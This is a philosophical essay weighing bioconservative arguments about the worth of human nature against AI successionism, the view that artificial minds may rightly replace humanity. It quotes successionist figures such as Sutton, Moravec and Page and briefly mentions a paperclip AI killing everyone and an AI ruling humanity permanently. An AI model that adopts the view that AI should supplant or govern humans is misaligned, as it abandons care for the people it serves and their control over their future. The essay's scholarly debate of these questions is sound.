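# Is human nature worth preserving for its own sake? Bioconservative arguments and AI successors

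## What do bioconservatives claim, and why does AI succession put the claim to the test?

Bioconservatism is the view that people should not use technology to alter or replace basic features of human nature, even where the change looks like an improvement. These features include a body that ages and dies, birth from parents rather than by design, and the needs and emotions that come with being a human animal. Transhumanism is the opposing view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, and perhaps ought to. For decades the two sides argued mainly about drugs, genetic engineering, cloning and longer lifespans. The debate now includes a more radical proposal, AI successionism, which holds that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to take humanity's place.

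AI succession is a harder and clearer case for bioconservatives than human enhancement. A child with a few edited genes is still human in most respects, so bioconservatives and their critics can argue about whether the editing has taken away anything of value. A world populated only by artificial minds would contain no human nature, so if human nature is valuable for its own sake, all of that value would be lost.

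### The bioconservative tradition

The biologist Julian Huxley was one of the first to use the word "transhumanism", in a 1957 essay. *What is Bioconservatism?* (Suuronen, 2024) quotes his hope that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, with mankind as "managing director" of the business of evolution. The writer and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis had already opposed remaking human nature in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He feared that the generation that learned to do it would rule all later generations, with no moral standard left to guide it except its own impulses. The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), feared that technology had become powerful enough to end or deform human existence, and concluded that people have a duty to see that genuine human life continues.

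Biotechnology made these fears more specific. Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, worried that cloning and similar techniques would turn procreation into manufacture and erode human dignity. Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist, worried in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that genetic engineering could change the shared biological nature that he saw as the basis of human rights. Jürgen Habermas, the German social philosopher, feared that a person whose genes someone else had chosen could no longer see herself as the author of her own life or as the chooser's equal. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objected to the desire for mastery behind enhancement because he thought it destroys people's sense that their abilities and their children are gifts.

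Kass chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics when it published *Beyond Therapy* in 2003, and Fukuyama and Sandel were members. The report's main concern was that people who used medicine to get better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls might lose the effort, attachments and shape of life that make such goods worth having.

Suuronen cites a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that bioconservatism has allied religious conservatives on the right with environmentalists on the left, though they traditionally shared little. Habermas, who is on the left, said in 2011 that nobody could call him a conservative in politics but that he would "happily" answer to "bioconservative". Suuronen sorts these thinkers into two kinds. Fukuyama defends human nature itself, which he takes to be largely a matter of genes. Habermas, and before him the political theorist Hannah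 Arendt, deny that humans have a fixed essence and defend the conditions under which people can meet as free and equal agents. For Arendt, those conditions include mortality and the capacity to begin something new.

The division matters more for artificial minds than it did for genetic enhancement. On Fukuyama's account, an artificial mind lacks what is valuable simply because it lacks the human genome. This is much less clear on Habermas's account, because nothing he says rules out equal relations among artificial minds that nobody designed to serve another's plan. Several of the worries above also concern what enhancement would do to people, including who would rule, who would feel like a product, and who would lose the taste for effort. These worries are serious, but a person could have all of them without believing that human nature is valuable in itself. Some distinctions about value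 help show which arguments need that belief.

### An heirloom and its replica

A thing has instrumental value because of what it brings about, as money does. It has final value if it matters for its own sake; happiness and friendship are the usual candidates. Many writers call final value "intrinsic value", but in the narrow sense, intrinsic value depends only on a thing's own properties, not on its history or its relations to other things. Christine Korsgaard separated the two ideas in "Two Distinctions in Goodness" (1983), distinguishing whether people value something as an end from where its value comes from.

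Suppose a woman owns her grandmother's wedding ring, and a jeweller makes an exact replica, with the same amount of gold and the same scratches. If she cares only about adornment or resale, the ring is only a carrier of value, meaning that it matters because it holds or produces something else that matters. She could then exchange it for the replica without loss, or for a finer ring with some gain. Most people would refuse. If they are right to refuse, the ring has final value, which means it matters for its own sake. But that value is not intrinsic in the narrow sense, because the two rings share all their own properties and differ only in their past.

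Many people would think that secretly swapping the ring wrongs its owner, even though the substitute would serve the grandmother's memory equally well. A sceptic may still be right that the ring matters only because it serves that memory.

A bioconservative who says that human nature has final value could mean two different things. Human embodiment or finitude may be good because of what it is, in which case a species on another planet with the same features would have the same value. Or humanity may matter the way a grandmother's ring does, because of its history or because it is ours. The second reading explains rather well why a superior substitute would not do. But it gives an outsider no particular reason to value humanity, just as a stranger has no particular reason to care about someone else's grandmother's ring.

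### The successionist argument

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher and entrepreneur, puts the opposite case with an image. As the journalist Sigal Samuel reports in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter piece for Vox, he describes consciousness, meaning the capacity for experience and moral value, as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it at present. If another torch could take the flame much further, he asks, why not let it? Set out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

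1. The only things that matter for their own sake are conscious experience, welfare and good values.
2. None of these depends on biology. A mind running on computer hardware could have them all.
3. Human beings therefore matter as carriers of these things, and human biology matters only so far as it supports them.
4. Artificial minds could be better carriers: there could be more of them, they could last longer and spread further, and they might have kinds of experience closed to humans.
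5. A better carrier may replace a worse one without loss.
6. So artificial minds may replace humanity.

The argument depends mostly on the word "only" in its first step. Nearly everyone agrees that consciousness, welfare and good values matter. Bioconservatives dispute either the claim that nothing else matters or the fifth step, which treats a valuable thing that already exists as if it mattered only for what it contains. The conclusion is also only that making way is permissible. To show that it is a duty, a successionist needs the further premise that people ought to bring about whatever outcome is best.

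None of the six steps requires contempt for human beings. Some successionists do seem to feel it, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a sceptical essay on how the doctrine spreads, lists a low opinion of humanity among the ideas that make replacement easier to accept. That bears on the doctrine's appeal, not on whether the six steps are sound. Nor does the argument depend on maximising some strange quantity. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* agrees that any calculation that ranks a uniform cloud of gas as the most valuable thing must be wrong, but points out that replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, would also be a form of successionism, and would not involve pushing anything to infinity. The reader adds that one might gladly replace many poorer forests with a superb one, while keeping some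 others for variety.

The classic statement of AI succession is *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who foresaw a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring had usurped it. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (Charles T. Rubin, 2003), an early critical study in The New Atlantis, quotes Moravec's view that a person is the pattern and process going on in head and body: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." Rubin also reconstructs the next step in the argument, which is that if human distinctiveness is only one biological configuration among others, special concern for its survival begins to look like "speciesism", or giving beings different moral weight merely because of their species.

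Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly made that charge against Elon Musk in 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark recounts the quarrel in his book *Life 3.0*, and Landymore repeats his account in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. According to Tegmark, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. This is Tegmark's recollection of a conversation at a birthday party, so it is weak evidence of what Page thinks now.

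Richard Sutton's views are better documented. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, and he received the Turing Award in March 2025. That year David A. Price interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," Sutton answered. He added that most species go extinct, and that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their end would be OK. In that answer, he did not claim that humans are holding the universe back. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him more bluntly, as saying that succession to AI is inevitable and that "we should not resist" it.

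It is hard to say how many people agree, and the two accounts here are impressions from within a small community. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told Price that the believers are few but hold very influential positions. Samuel found staff from major AI laboratories at a gathering that Faggella organised and judged that the view is no longer fringe.

### Neighbouring views

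The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a committed critic of both successionism and transhumanism, insists on the difference between these easily confused views. Torres (2026) observes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that many technologists who expect "posthumans" to inherit the future want those posthumans to be transformed versions of people now alive. They hope to merge with machines or upload their minds. A successionist accepts new minds, built from scratch, that displace humanity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew the same contrast in a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*. He wrote that humans could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or they could work out a successful merge. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system, so the metaphor makes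 humanity a mere carrier for its successor.

Moravec falls on both sides of this line, since he expected some people to become machines and the rest to lose out to them. For a bioconservative, the difference may be smaller than technologists suppose, because uploading also gives up the body. But a transhumanist, unlike a successionist, can at least say that somebody survives the change.

Torres also distinguishes replacement from coexistence, in which new kinds of mind arrive and biological humans live on beside them. Torres thinks coexistence is implausible in practice because more capable beings would have little reason to leave resources to less capable ones. That is a prediction, and a person can wish for coexistence without contradiction. Handing over control differs from both, because humans survive but no longer govern themselves. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes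 an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee calls this "not my preferred outcome" but still thinks it much better than everyone dying.

### A successor that shares human values

Most objections to AI succession have nothing to do with human nature. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a familiar bad scenario in which an AI whose one goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. The AI isn't conscious, makes no art, and erases the records of human history to use their atoms. Page and Sutton could object to this as firmly as any bioconservative, because nothing they hope AI will carry on would survive.

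Much of Rubin's reply to Moravec is also of this sort. Rubin's main argument in the New Atlantis essay is that the machines would be so unlike their makers that nobody can call their world better. Rubin writes that love, curiosity and compassion are human characteristics, and that there is no reason to expect any of them once humanity is gone. This is a strong reply to Moravec, because Moravec conceded that competition would eventually change every surviving mind completely. It is a weaker defence of human nature, because it is an argument against trusting machines with unknown values. A successionist can accept that argument and promise to build machines with better values.

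A thought experiment can isolate the disputed question by assuming that AI successors turn out as promised. A value-sharing successor is an artificial mind stipulated to be conscious and to hold the values humans would endorse, so that only its not being human is in question. It is kind and curious, it can suffer and rejoice, and it cares about justice and perhaps about music. The thought experiment should also exclude killing, because murder is wrong whatever takes the victims' place. In this scenario, people freely have fewer and fewer children, the last humans die in old age, and the successors mourn them and carry on. The question is whether anything of value has been lost that the successors do not replace.

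Nobody knows how to build such a mind or confirm that it was conscious, and the stipulation implies nothing about whether anyone will. It is an idealization, like a frictionless plane in physics. Some bioconservatives will reply that it contains a hidden contradiction. Rubin holds that courage and charity are inseparable from human finitude, and if so, a machine without finitude could not fully share those values. His claim is substantive and needs its own argument.

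The phrase "values humans would endorse" raises another difficulty, because many humans would endorse the continuation of humanity. A mind that shared that value would not want to replace humans, and the bioconservative would win by definition. The stipulation therefore has to cover only the values that both sides accept and leave this one open.

Some people do hold the disputed value. *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay in the online debate, rejects replacement even by a "sufficiently aligned" AI, meaning one whose goals fit human values well enough. The writer would prefer a future in which actual human descendants spread across the planets, even if they did so more slowly and with less total welfare. The essay also accepts that building a worthy successor would be worth trying if extinction were nearly certain anyway. Successionism in the sense at issue means stepping aside because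 the successor is better, so leaving a successor because humanity is dying out doesn't count.

### Four tests and three conclusions

Any argument that human nature gives a reason to prefer humans to a value-sharing successor has to answer four questions.

1. Which feature of human beings is said to matter?
2. Why does it matter in itself, and not merely as a means to something else?
3. Must a successor lack it?
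4. How much can it outweigh?

The second and third questions are hard to satisfy together. Human DNA satisfies the third, since an artificial mind has none, but it is hard to explain why a molecule should matter for its own sake, and Sutton's remark has force here. The capacity for love easily satisfies the second, but a successor that shares our values has it too, so it gives no reason to prefer humans. A successful argument needs a feature that is plainly worth caring about and that no machine could have. There are few candidates: mortality, dependence on other bodies, being born rather than designed, and a place in a particular history.

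Defenders of human nature address the fourth question least often. A feature could have real final value and still matter little compared with the welfare of an enormous number of digital minds. *Why I am not a successionist* does address this tradeoff by accepting a future with less total welfare, but it does not say how much less would be too much.

Writers in this field also argue for different conclusions, and they do not always say which. The most modest is that people should not build AI successors. One can reach this conclusion from caution alone, without any belief about the worth of human nature, because a mistake about whether the machines are conscious could leave a universe with no conscious beings.

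A second conclusion is that humans are permitted to prefer humans. This rests on what philosophers call an agent-relative reason, one that applies to a particular agent because of that agent's relation to something. For example, a father may save his own child before a stranger's without thinking his child is more valuable. If the preference for humanity is like this, it permits people to resist replacement, but it gives an impartial observer no reason to take their side. It also might not forbid humans to step aside if they choose.

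The most ambitious conclusion is that any agent, human or AI, ought to preserve humanity. Jonas's duty is of this kind. It would bind even people who had grown tired of the species. It would also bind the value-sharing successor, giving it a reason of its own to keep human beings in existence.

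## What is human nature, and why should evolved traits have any moral authority?

Bioconservatives want to protect human nature, but they use the phrase for at least four different things. It can mean an essence, the set of properties that makes a creature human. It can mean the traits that evolution has made typical of the species. Philosophers who follow Aristotle use it for a form of life with its own standards of doing well and badly. Fukuyama uses it for a complicated whole that he calls Factor X and thinks gives people their dignity. Critics object to all four on much the same grounds. They argue that cruelty is as natural as kindness, so showing that a trait is part of human nature isn't enough to show that it is worth keeping.

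### Essences after Darwin

On the oldest account, human nature is the set of properties that all and only humans have and that make them human. *A Plea for Human Nature* (Machery, 2008) mentions reason, morality, humour, knowledge of death and language as traditional candidates. Descartes, who chose language, thought a machine might utter words but could never give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. Language models now do this routinely, so his test no longer separates people from machines.

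The search for an essence draws on the Aristotelian idea that a thing's form helps to cause what it becomes. A kitten grows into a cat because it has the form of a cat. In *Imago DEI*, an essay for the Heritage Foundation, Mary Harrington (2024) describes how European thinkers from William of Ockham onwards gave up the idea of such causes, and how this freed people to take nature apart and rebuild it for their own purposes. She still wants conservatives to treat a stable human nature as a working premise, whatever its ultimate status. That explains why someone might want humans to have an essence, but it isn't evidence that they have one.

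David Hull's *On Human Nature* (1986) makes the standard argument against basing ethics on human nature. Hull, a philosopher of biology, pointed out that natural selection can only work on a population whose members differ, so variation is part of what a species is. Any trait is therefore very unlikely to belong to every human being and to nothing else. Even if biologists found one that did, it would be largely an accident of the present moment, since earlier humans may have lacked it and later ones may lose it. Biologists also define a species by descent, not by such traits. A child who never learns to speak is human because her parents are, and a parrot that spoke perfect English would still be a parrot. Hull concluded that basing ethics on human nature means basing it on "historical happenstance".

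Descent at least separates humans from artificial successors, because no machine is biologically descended from humans. But descent is a relation to ancestors, not a quality such as reason or tenderness, so a person who values humanity for its descent values it for its history, as people value a grandmother's ring.

Machery accepts Hull's case against essences and proposes a weaker notion of human nature: the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. It includes walking on two legs, the capacity to speak and the fear of sudden noises. Nearly everybody believes that water is wet, but that belief is not part of human nature because people learn it from experience. Traits in this set need not be universal, unique to humans or permanent. A person who has lost the fear of sudden noises through a brain injury is still fully human.

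This version of human nature avoids Hull's objection because it is not meant to define who is human. Machery writes that human nature in his sense is "not normative", and that there is nothing wrong with lacking its properties. A bioconservative who adopts his definition has a respectable biological concept, but still needs to argue that the traits it covers are worth keeping. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology and critic of AI successionism, also rejects the idea of a human "blueprint", so one can oppose replacing humanity without believing in a fixed human essence.

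### Life forms

Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson, philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition, think the study of living things needs a richer notion than Machery's. Thompson begins with sentences such as "the tiger has four legs", which he calls natural-historical judgments. Together they describe a life form, meaning how creatures of a certain kind live. "The tiger has four legs" would still be true if a disease left all living tigers with three, because each of them would be missing a leg.

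Daniel Groll and Micah Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, argue that even critics of human nature rely on the idea of a life form. Their main target, the philosopher Allen Buchanan, takes human nature to be the traits that most mature humans have, that education and training cannot easily remove, and that help to explain widespread behaviour and the differences between humans and other animals. Groll and Lott reply that identifying a mature member of a species requires knowing how its members develop when nothing interrupts them. Observing what usually happens is not enough, because only a few out of thousands of mayflies reach adulthood. More basic descriptions also depend on the life form. Cell division is self-maintenance in a human being and reproduction in an amoeba, and one cannot tell which is happening from the chemistry alone.

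If this is right, describing a living thing involves a standard for judging it. A pigeon without wings lacks something it should have, but a hedgehog doesn't. Foot called meeting such a standard "natural goodness" and thought the idea applied to people as well as to plants and animals.

Hull's objection is weaker against life forms than against essences, because a life form does not have to appear in every individual or be unique to one species, and Groll and Lott accept that life forms change as species evolve. Tim Lewens, another philosopher of biology, objects that nothing in biology justifies this picture of a species' nature. Groll and Lott reply that biologists could not even identify the things they study without it.

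Groll and Lott show that biologists need some standard other than frequency, but it is less clear that the standard has to be Aristotle's. Many philosophers of biology would derive it from natural selection. On their view, a heart is for pumping because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts leave descendants. If a life form's norms come from natural selection, they reflect what once helped with reproduction, and a person could reasonably ask why she should care about them.

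### Fukuyama's argument from Factor X

Fukuyama wants human nature to support human rights, which Machery's definition does not allow it to do. Suuronen notes that Fukuyama defines human nature biologically, as the sum of the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and arise from genes rather than the environment.

1. Liberal democracies give all their members the same basic rights.
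2. Equal rights need a basis that all people share, whatever their class or talents, and that gives them a higher moral status than the rest of the natural world.
3. That basis is human nature. Moral order, Fukuyama writes, "comes from within human nature itself", and culture does not have to impose it.
4. No single ability is enough. What gives people their dignity is Factor X, a whole made up of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions.
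5. This whole depends on the genes typical of human beings, so biotechnology could damage it, perhaps without anyone noticing.
6. Governments should therefore allow medicine to heal people but should stop it from redesigning the species.

In a May 2002 talk on *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama supported aims that are "clearly therapeutic" and opposed attempts to improve the species. His argument does not rest on religion. In *Sorry, Our Souls Just Died* (2002), an extract from the book, he describes the Christian teaching that human dignity comes from being made in the image of God, but denies that faith is the only way to understand what it means to be human. A sympathetic reviewer in The Christian Century agreed that rights must be based on human nature, but complained that Fukuyama's version of it was thin and asked what had become of faith, hope and love.

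Hull would object to step 2. He asked why people "must all be essentially the same" to have human rights, and said he would stay suspicious of claims about human nature until somebody explained why. If Factor X is a list of abilities, some humans lack several of them. A newborn cannot reason or make moral choices, and some people never will. Fukuyama can answer that the whole counts, or the genes that normally produce it. But a whole with parts missing is hard to identify, and Hull argued that clusters of traits do no better than single traits at marking where a species begins and ends. The genes also vary from person to person.

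*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, by the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), distinguishes between dignity as moral status, which is a being's right to a basic level of respect, and dignity as a kind of excellence, which some people have much more of than others. Bostrom argues that enhanced descendants could have both. He also objects that Fukuyama treats moral status as if there were a fixed amount of it, so that admitting posthumans would push out infants or disabled people. When Western societies extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, nobody else had to lose theirs. Bostrom would extend it to any being that needs it, "flesh or silicon".

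The history supports Bostrom, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. Those earlier extensions succeeded partly because the excluded groups had the same abilities as everyone else, despite claims that they were inferior. Posthumans might really be superior in the respects that people use to justify rights. No past reform has tested whether equality would survive a real difference of that size.

Even if Fukuyama is right about enhancement, his argument is difficult to use against a value-sharing successor. Such a successor would reason, speak, feel and choose between right and wrong, so it would have everything on the Factor X list. Fukuyama could reply that the human whole is still different, but he would then have to name what the successor lacked, and his idea of Factor X does not specify this. If he named human genes, he would again have to explain why a molecule should matter for its own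 sake.

### The appeal to nature

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. He also argued that virtue can't be the same thing as what is natural, on either of two meanings of the word. If "natural" means "not miraculous", then every vice is natural too, and if it means "common", then heroic virtue is as unnatural as extreme brutality.

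John Stuart Mill took this further in his essay "Nature", published posthumously in 1874. If "nature" means everything that happens, including whatever people do, then telling people to follow it is pointless because they cannot do anything else. If it means what happens without human interference, Mill argued that following it would be both absurd and immoral. It would be absurd because all useful human action interferes with nature, and immoral because storms, famines and diseases kill and torment people every day in ways that would get a human being hanged. Bostrom makes the same point when he writes that Mother Nature, had she been a real parent, would have gone to jail for child abuse and murder.

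Darwin's theory strengthened the objection by explaining why natural traits are a mixture of good and bad. Selection keeps traits that helped ancestors leave descendants, and affection helped in some circumstances and violence in others. People therefore can't judge whether a trait is good from the fact that it evolved. They need a standard other than naturalness, and once they have one they can apply it directly, so whether a trait is natural makes no further difference to whether it is worth keeping.

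In an extract from *Our Posthuman Future* published by Macmillan, Fukuyama imagines a critic of his own position asking who is to say that dignity means keeping a set of emotional responses that are accidental by-products of evolution.

Buchanan (2008) makes the case most systematically in *Human nature and enhancement*, which defends two theses. The first is that altering or even destroying human nature is not wrong in itself, since human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones, and there is no reason to think that removing some of the bad would put the good at too much risk. The second is that our conception of the good does not depend on keeping human nature as it is, as some people fear, because we already use that conception to judge human nature. Buchanan later compared human nature to a painter's canvas, which limits what anyone can paint on it. Those limits are no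 reason to keep the canvas if a different one would allow a better picture, and no reason to change it either.

Bostrom's main target is Kass, who asked for "a particular regard and respect" for the nature that humans have received as a gift. Bostrom answers that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned, and gives cancer, malaria and dementia as examples that people rightly refuse. These examples are weak against Kass, a physician who has no objection to curing diseases. Bostrom makes a stronger objection when he says that human nature is a rich source of murder, rape, torture and racism, among other things. Anyone who respects human nature as a whole has to explain what it means to respect these tendencies. Bostrom also concedes, though readers often overlook it, that particular ways of changing human nature could be debasing.

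### Parental love and hostility to outsiders

People may want to keep one common, plausibly evolved trait and weaken another. Machery mentions both parents' investment in their children and bias against members of other groups as likely parts of human nature. Both are common, and evolution could plausibly explain both, since children with devoted parents were more likely to survive, and people who stood together against rival groups may have done better than people who didn't. Yet most parents would be horrified by a safe drug that weakened their love for their children, while many people would be glad of one that weakened their hostility to strangers.

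Hostility to strangers and parental love are both natural, so naturalness cannot explain why we judge them differently. A better explanation is that hostility makes people misjudge strangers and helps to start wars, while children need love and loving a child is a good part of a parent's life. These judgments about harm, truth and love would still hold if the traits had no evolutionary history. They would also support impartial kindness to strangers, even if everyone who felt it had to be taught it.

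We make the same kinds of judgments about the different effects of a single trait. A father's love for his son gets him out of bed at three in the morning, but it may also lead him to bribe a school to admit the boy. Most people would condemn the bribe even though it comes from a natural affection, without concluding that the affection itself is bad.

Aristotelians have a good reply to one part of this. They never claimed that whatever is common is good. Groll and Lott imagine that nine in ten adults have a heart defect that makes them nap at three every afternoon. The nap would meet Buchanan's definition of human nature, but it would not be part of the human life form, because it results from a malfunctioning heart. Groll and Lott say the same of bias against outsiders. Calling an attitude "bias" implies that somebody has weighed things badly, so bias is a malfunction of the human mind,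 however widespread it is.

But calling the trait a "bias" already classes it as a defect. A neutral observer would say only that humans favour their own group and drive strangers away. A field guide to wolves would include behaviour like this, and nobody would call a wolf defective for defending its territory. Leaving the same behaviour out of a field guide to humans requires a further reason. Foot's was that humans act on reasons and cannot live well together without justice and the keeping of promises. That is plausible, but it is an argument about what reason and a good life require, and a value-sharing successor could follow it as well as we can.

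Groll and Lott acknowledge this. They say that the idea of a life form, like the idea of well-being, gives no guidance until someone specifies what it consists of. They do not specify this themselves, and they think their view gives modest support to enhancement, if anything.

Martha Nussbaum makes the ethical judgment explicit by asking which capabilities people need to live with dignity. Her list includes bodily health, practical reason, friendship and play. According to *Human nature and the transhuman* (2023), this supplies a notion of human essence that can set limits to the transformation of humanity without relying on mere bias. It avoids Hull's objection because it does not depend on a biological definition of the species, and it avoids the appeal to nature because the capabilities are on the list for their value. But the fact that they are human then adds nothing to the case for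 protecting them. If a machine could reason, love and play, it would have at least part of what made the human essence worth protecting.

### What can be good for beings like us

Groll and Lott offer a different reply to Buchanan. They grant that human nature contains bad things but insist that it limits what can benefit a human being. Sunshine is good for a cactus and a mountain stream is good for a salmon because each helps the creature live as its kind lives. A human baby at the bottom of the stream would drown. They argue that all benefit works this way, including improvements that go beyond what is normal. Running at 150 miles an hour might be good for a tiger, but only because it would help the tiger hunt and eat, which tigers do anyway.

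Then they ask whether it would be good for a tiger to do philosophy. An ordinary tiger would get nothing out of a philosophy group, and a tiger altered enough to enjoy one would have such different capacities that it would no longer be a tiger but what they call a "phiger". They conclude that philosophy is not good for any tiger. Similarly, they argue, nobody can justify a truly radical enhancement of people by saying that it will be good for us, because the result would no longer be us. They allow that gradual change over many generations is different, and could take the human form a long way from where it is now.

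This is the strongest of the Aristotelian arguments, and it weakens the usual case for transhumanism, that people alive today would be better off as posthumans. But it depends on the claim that an individual cannot survive a big enough change in the kind of being it is. Someone who agrees with Moravec that a person is a pattern will reject that claim. Bostrom would also ask how much change is too much. He observes that people who read, live in cities and talk on telephones might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, yet they have not lost their dignity.

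The argument is much weaker against AI succession. A successionist claims that the world would be better with other minds in it, and need not claim that replacement would be good for humans. Those minds would not be defective humans, just as a hedgehog is not a defective pigeon. If they had a form of life at all, they would have their own way of flourishing and their own standards for it. Aristotelians might deny that an artefact can have a good of its own, since the standards for a knife come from the people who use it. That is reasonable for a knife, but harder to maintain for a mind that can suffer and rejoice, as the value-sharing successor can by definition.

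Thompson's standards also do not rank one life form above another. He explains what makes a good mayfly, but not why there should be mayflies. An Aristotelian can therefore refuse to call artificial minds better specimens than humans, since there is no common scale for the two. But life forms alone also give her no reason to say that the human form ought to continue.

Some defenders of human nature will say that Buchanan's standard is less independent than he supposes, because humans worked out their ideas about harm and love while living human lives and never judged their nature from outside it. They did, but that explains where the standard came from, not how widely it applies. Humans also discovered arithmetic, and it isn't true only for humans. If cruelty is bad because of what it does to its victims, it is bad for any creature that can be a victim, and an artificial mind that shared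 human values would know that too.

### Keeping the whole, faults included

Other bioconservatives doubt that anyone can separate the good traits from the bad. Fukuyama argued in *Foreign Policy* in 2004 that people without feelings of exclusivity would not be loyal to those close to them, and that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. If he is right, a drug that reduced hostility to outsiders might also weaken the attachments that make a family or a country worth belonging to.

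This is a reason to be careful about altering people, but its strength depends on facts nobody yet knows. Buchanan denies that there is any general reason to expect such losses. In These Times' *All Too Human*, a hostile review of Fukuyama's book, argues that if the genome is a fragile and extremely complex whole, genetic engineers will not get far with traits such as memory or competitiveness, and Fukuyama has less to fear.

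How this affects the argument about successors depends on why the traits go together. If loyalty and hostility are connected only because of how human brains happened to evolve, an artificial mind might have the loyalty without the hostility, and it is hard to see that as a defect. Love and the risk of grief seem more deeply connected. Groll and Lott observe that the openness and trust that love requires are what expose people to heartbreak. But if no being could love without that exposure, a successor that loved would also be exposed to heartbreak.

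A person can also value the whole without thinking that the faults are useful, as people do with their friends. A man may be fond of a friend who is vain and always late, and not want to exchange him for a more punctual one. His loyalty does not make the vanity a virtue, and he might be pleased if the friend became less vain. Some supporters of enhancement are suspicious of this kind of attachment to human nature. The New Atlantis' *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law* quotes the bioethicist Ronald M. Green, who calls such reservations mere "status quo bias", and Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed a "reversal test" to detect that bias. Even if the attachment is reasonable, it is to humanity in particular and implies nothing about the worth of other kinds of mind, which might be just as attached to their own nature.

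The appeal-to-nature objection therefore refutes the inferences from "natural" to "good" and from "unnatural" to "wrong". *Can We Care about Nature?*, a chapter on the enhancement debate, defends a more moderate concern for nature that relies on neither. The objection also does not show that natural things lack final value. Parental love evolved and may well be good for its own sake. Its origin in blind selection counts neither for nor against it. Successionists sometimes forget this when they dismiss human traits as accidents of biology, yet they prize consciousness, which first arose on Earth through the same process. Bioconservatives need to explain why particular human features, such as a mortal body that depends on other people, are good.

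## Do embodiment, dependence and mortality give human life a value that machines would lack?

Human beings have bodies that need constant feeding and repair. They depend on other people's care at the start of life and often at the end, and they die. Bioconservatives tend to group these facts under a word such as "finitude" or "vulnerability", and to say that a machine would lack whatever value they give to human life. These facts don't always occur together, though. An octopus has a body and a short life, but nobody cares for it after it hatches. Bioconservatives therefore need a separate argument for each fact.

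In each case it also matters how the limit is supposed to be connected with something good. The limit might be good in itself. It might be a necessary part of something good, as danger is part of courage. A soldier who crosses a field knowing that the enemy is firing blanks is not being brave. Or the limit might only cause something good, as a deadline makes a student finish her essay. If her friend finishes his without a deadline because he enjoys writing, his essay is no worse for it.

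A limit that only causes a good has only instrumental value. If mortality matters only because it makes people work hard, a machine that worked hard for another reason would lack nothing by being immortal. But if a limit is good in itself, or if some good cannot exist without it, removing the limit means losing something valuable for its own sake. When a soldier acts bravely under fire, the act is valuable in this way and the danger is not, but the act could not be brave without the danger.

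### Metabolism and concern

Hans Jonas set out a theory of what separates living things from everything else in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He returned to it in a 1991 Amsterdam lecture, "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality", which later appeared in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (2009).

A stone lasts without doing anything, and it stays the same stone because it keeps the same particles. An organism lasts only by taking in matter, using it and getting rid of it. If a biologist examined an animal twice, a long time apart, and found exactly the same particles, she would conclude that it had died soon after her first visit. So an organism doesn't depend on any particular bit of matter, but it can never stop needing more. *The Burden that Makes us Feel* (2026), an article on Jonas's view of death, calls this combination "needy freedom". Jonas says an atom would continue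 to exist if the whole world around it disappeared, whereas a mouse would not.

Jonas derives value from this need. A living thing must keep acting in order to exist, so things around it can help or threaten it, and it always has something to lose. Ezequiel Di Paolo, in his review *"The Phenomenon of Life", by Hans Jonas*, describes metabolism on this account as "a centre of concern". Jonas thinks every other value depends on feeling, because nothing can be worthwhile unless somebody feels it, and he suspects that feeling began very faintly in the first cells. He also speculates, though he cannot prove it, that mortality was the narrow gate through which value entered an indifferent universe.

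A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates what he thinks machines lack. Its manufacturer set its goals, and reaching them does nothing to keep it in existence. It returns to its dock when its battery runs low, which looks rather like hunger, but if it fails to get there it stops on the carpet undamaged, and its owner can charge it next week.

If Jonas is right, the risk of death is part of what caring is, not just a cause of it, and a being with nothing to lose could not care about anything. His argument is open to doubt. Grass and bacteria metabolise, but most people don't believe that anything feels bad to them. *Encounter and Otherness*, an article on Jonas's reading of metabolism, discusses the charge that he projects human inwardness onto other organisms, and finds it partly misguided but still useful for exposing ambiguities in his view. Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy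 of Hans Jonas*, criticises him for applying the word "freedom" to organisms in general. Jonas answers that we know from the inside what it is to be a living body, which is good evidence that living bodies can feel but no evidence that only they can.

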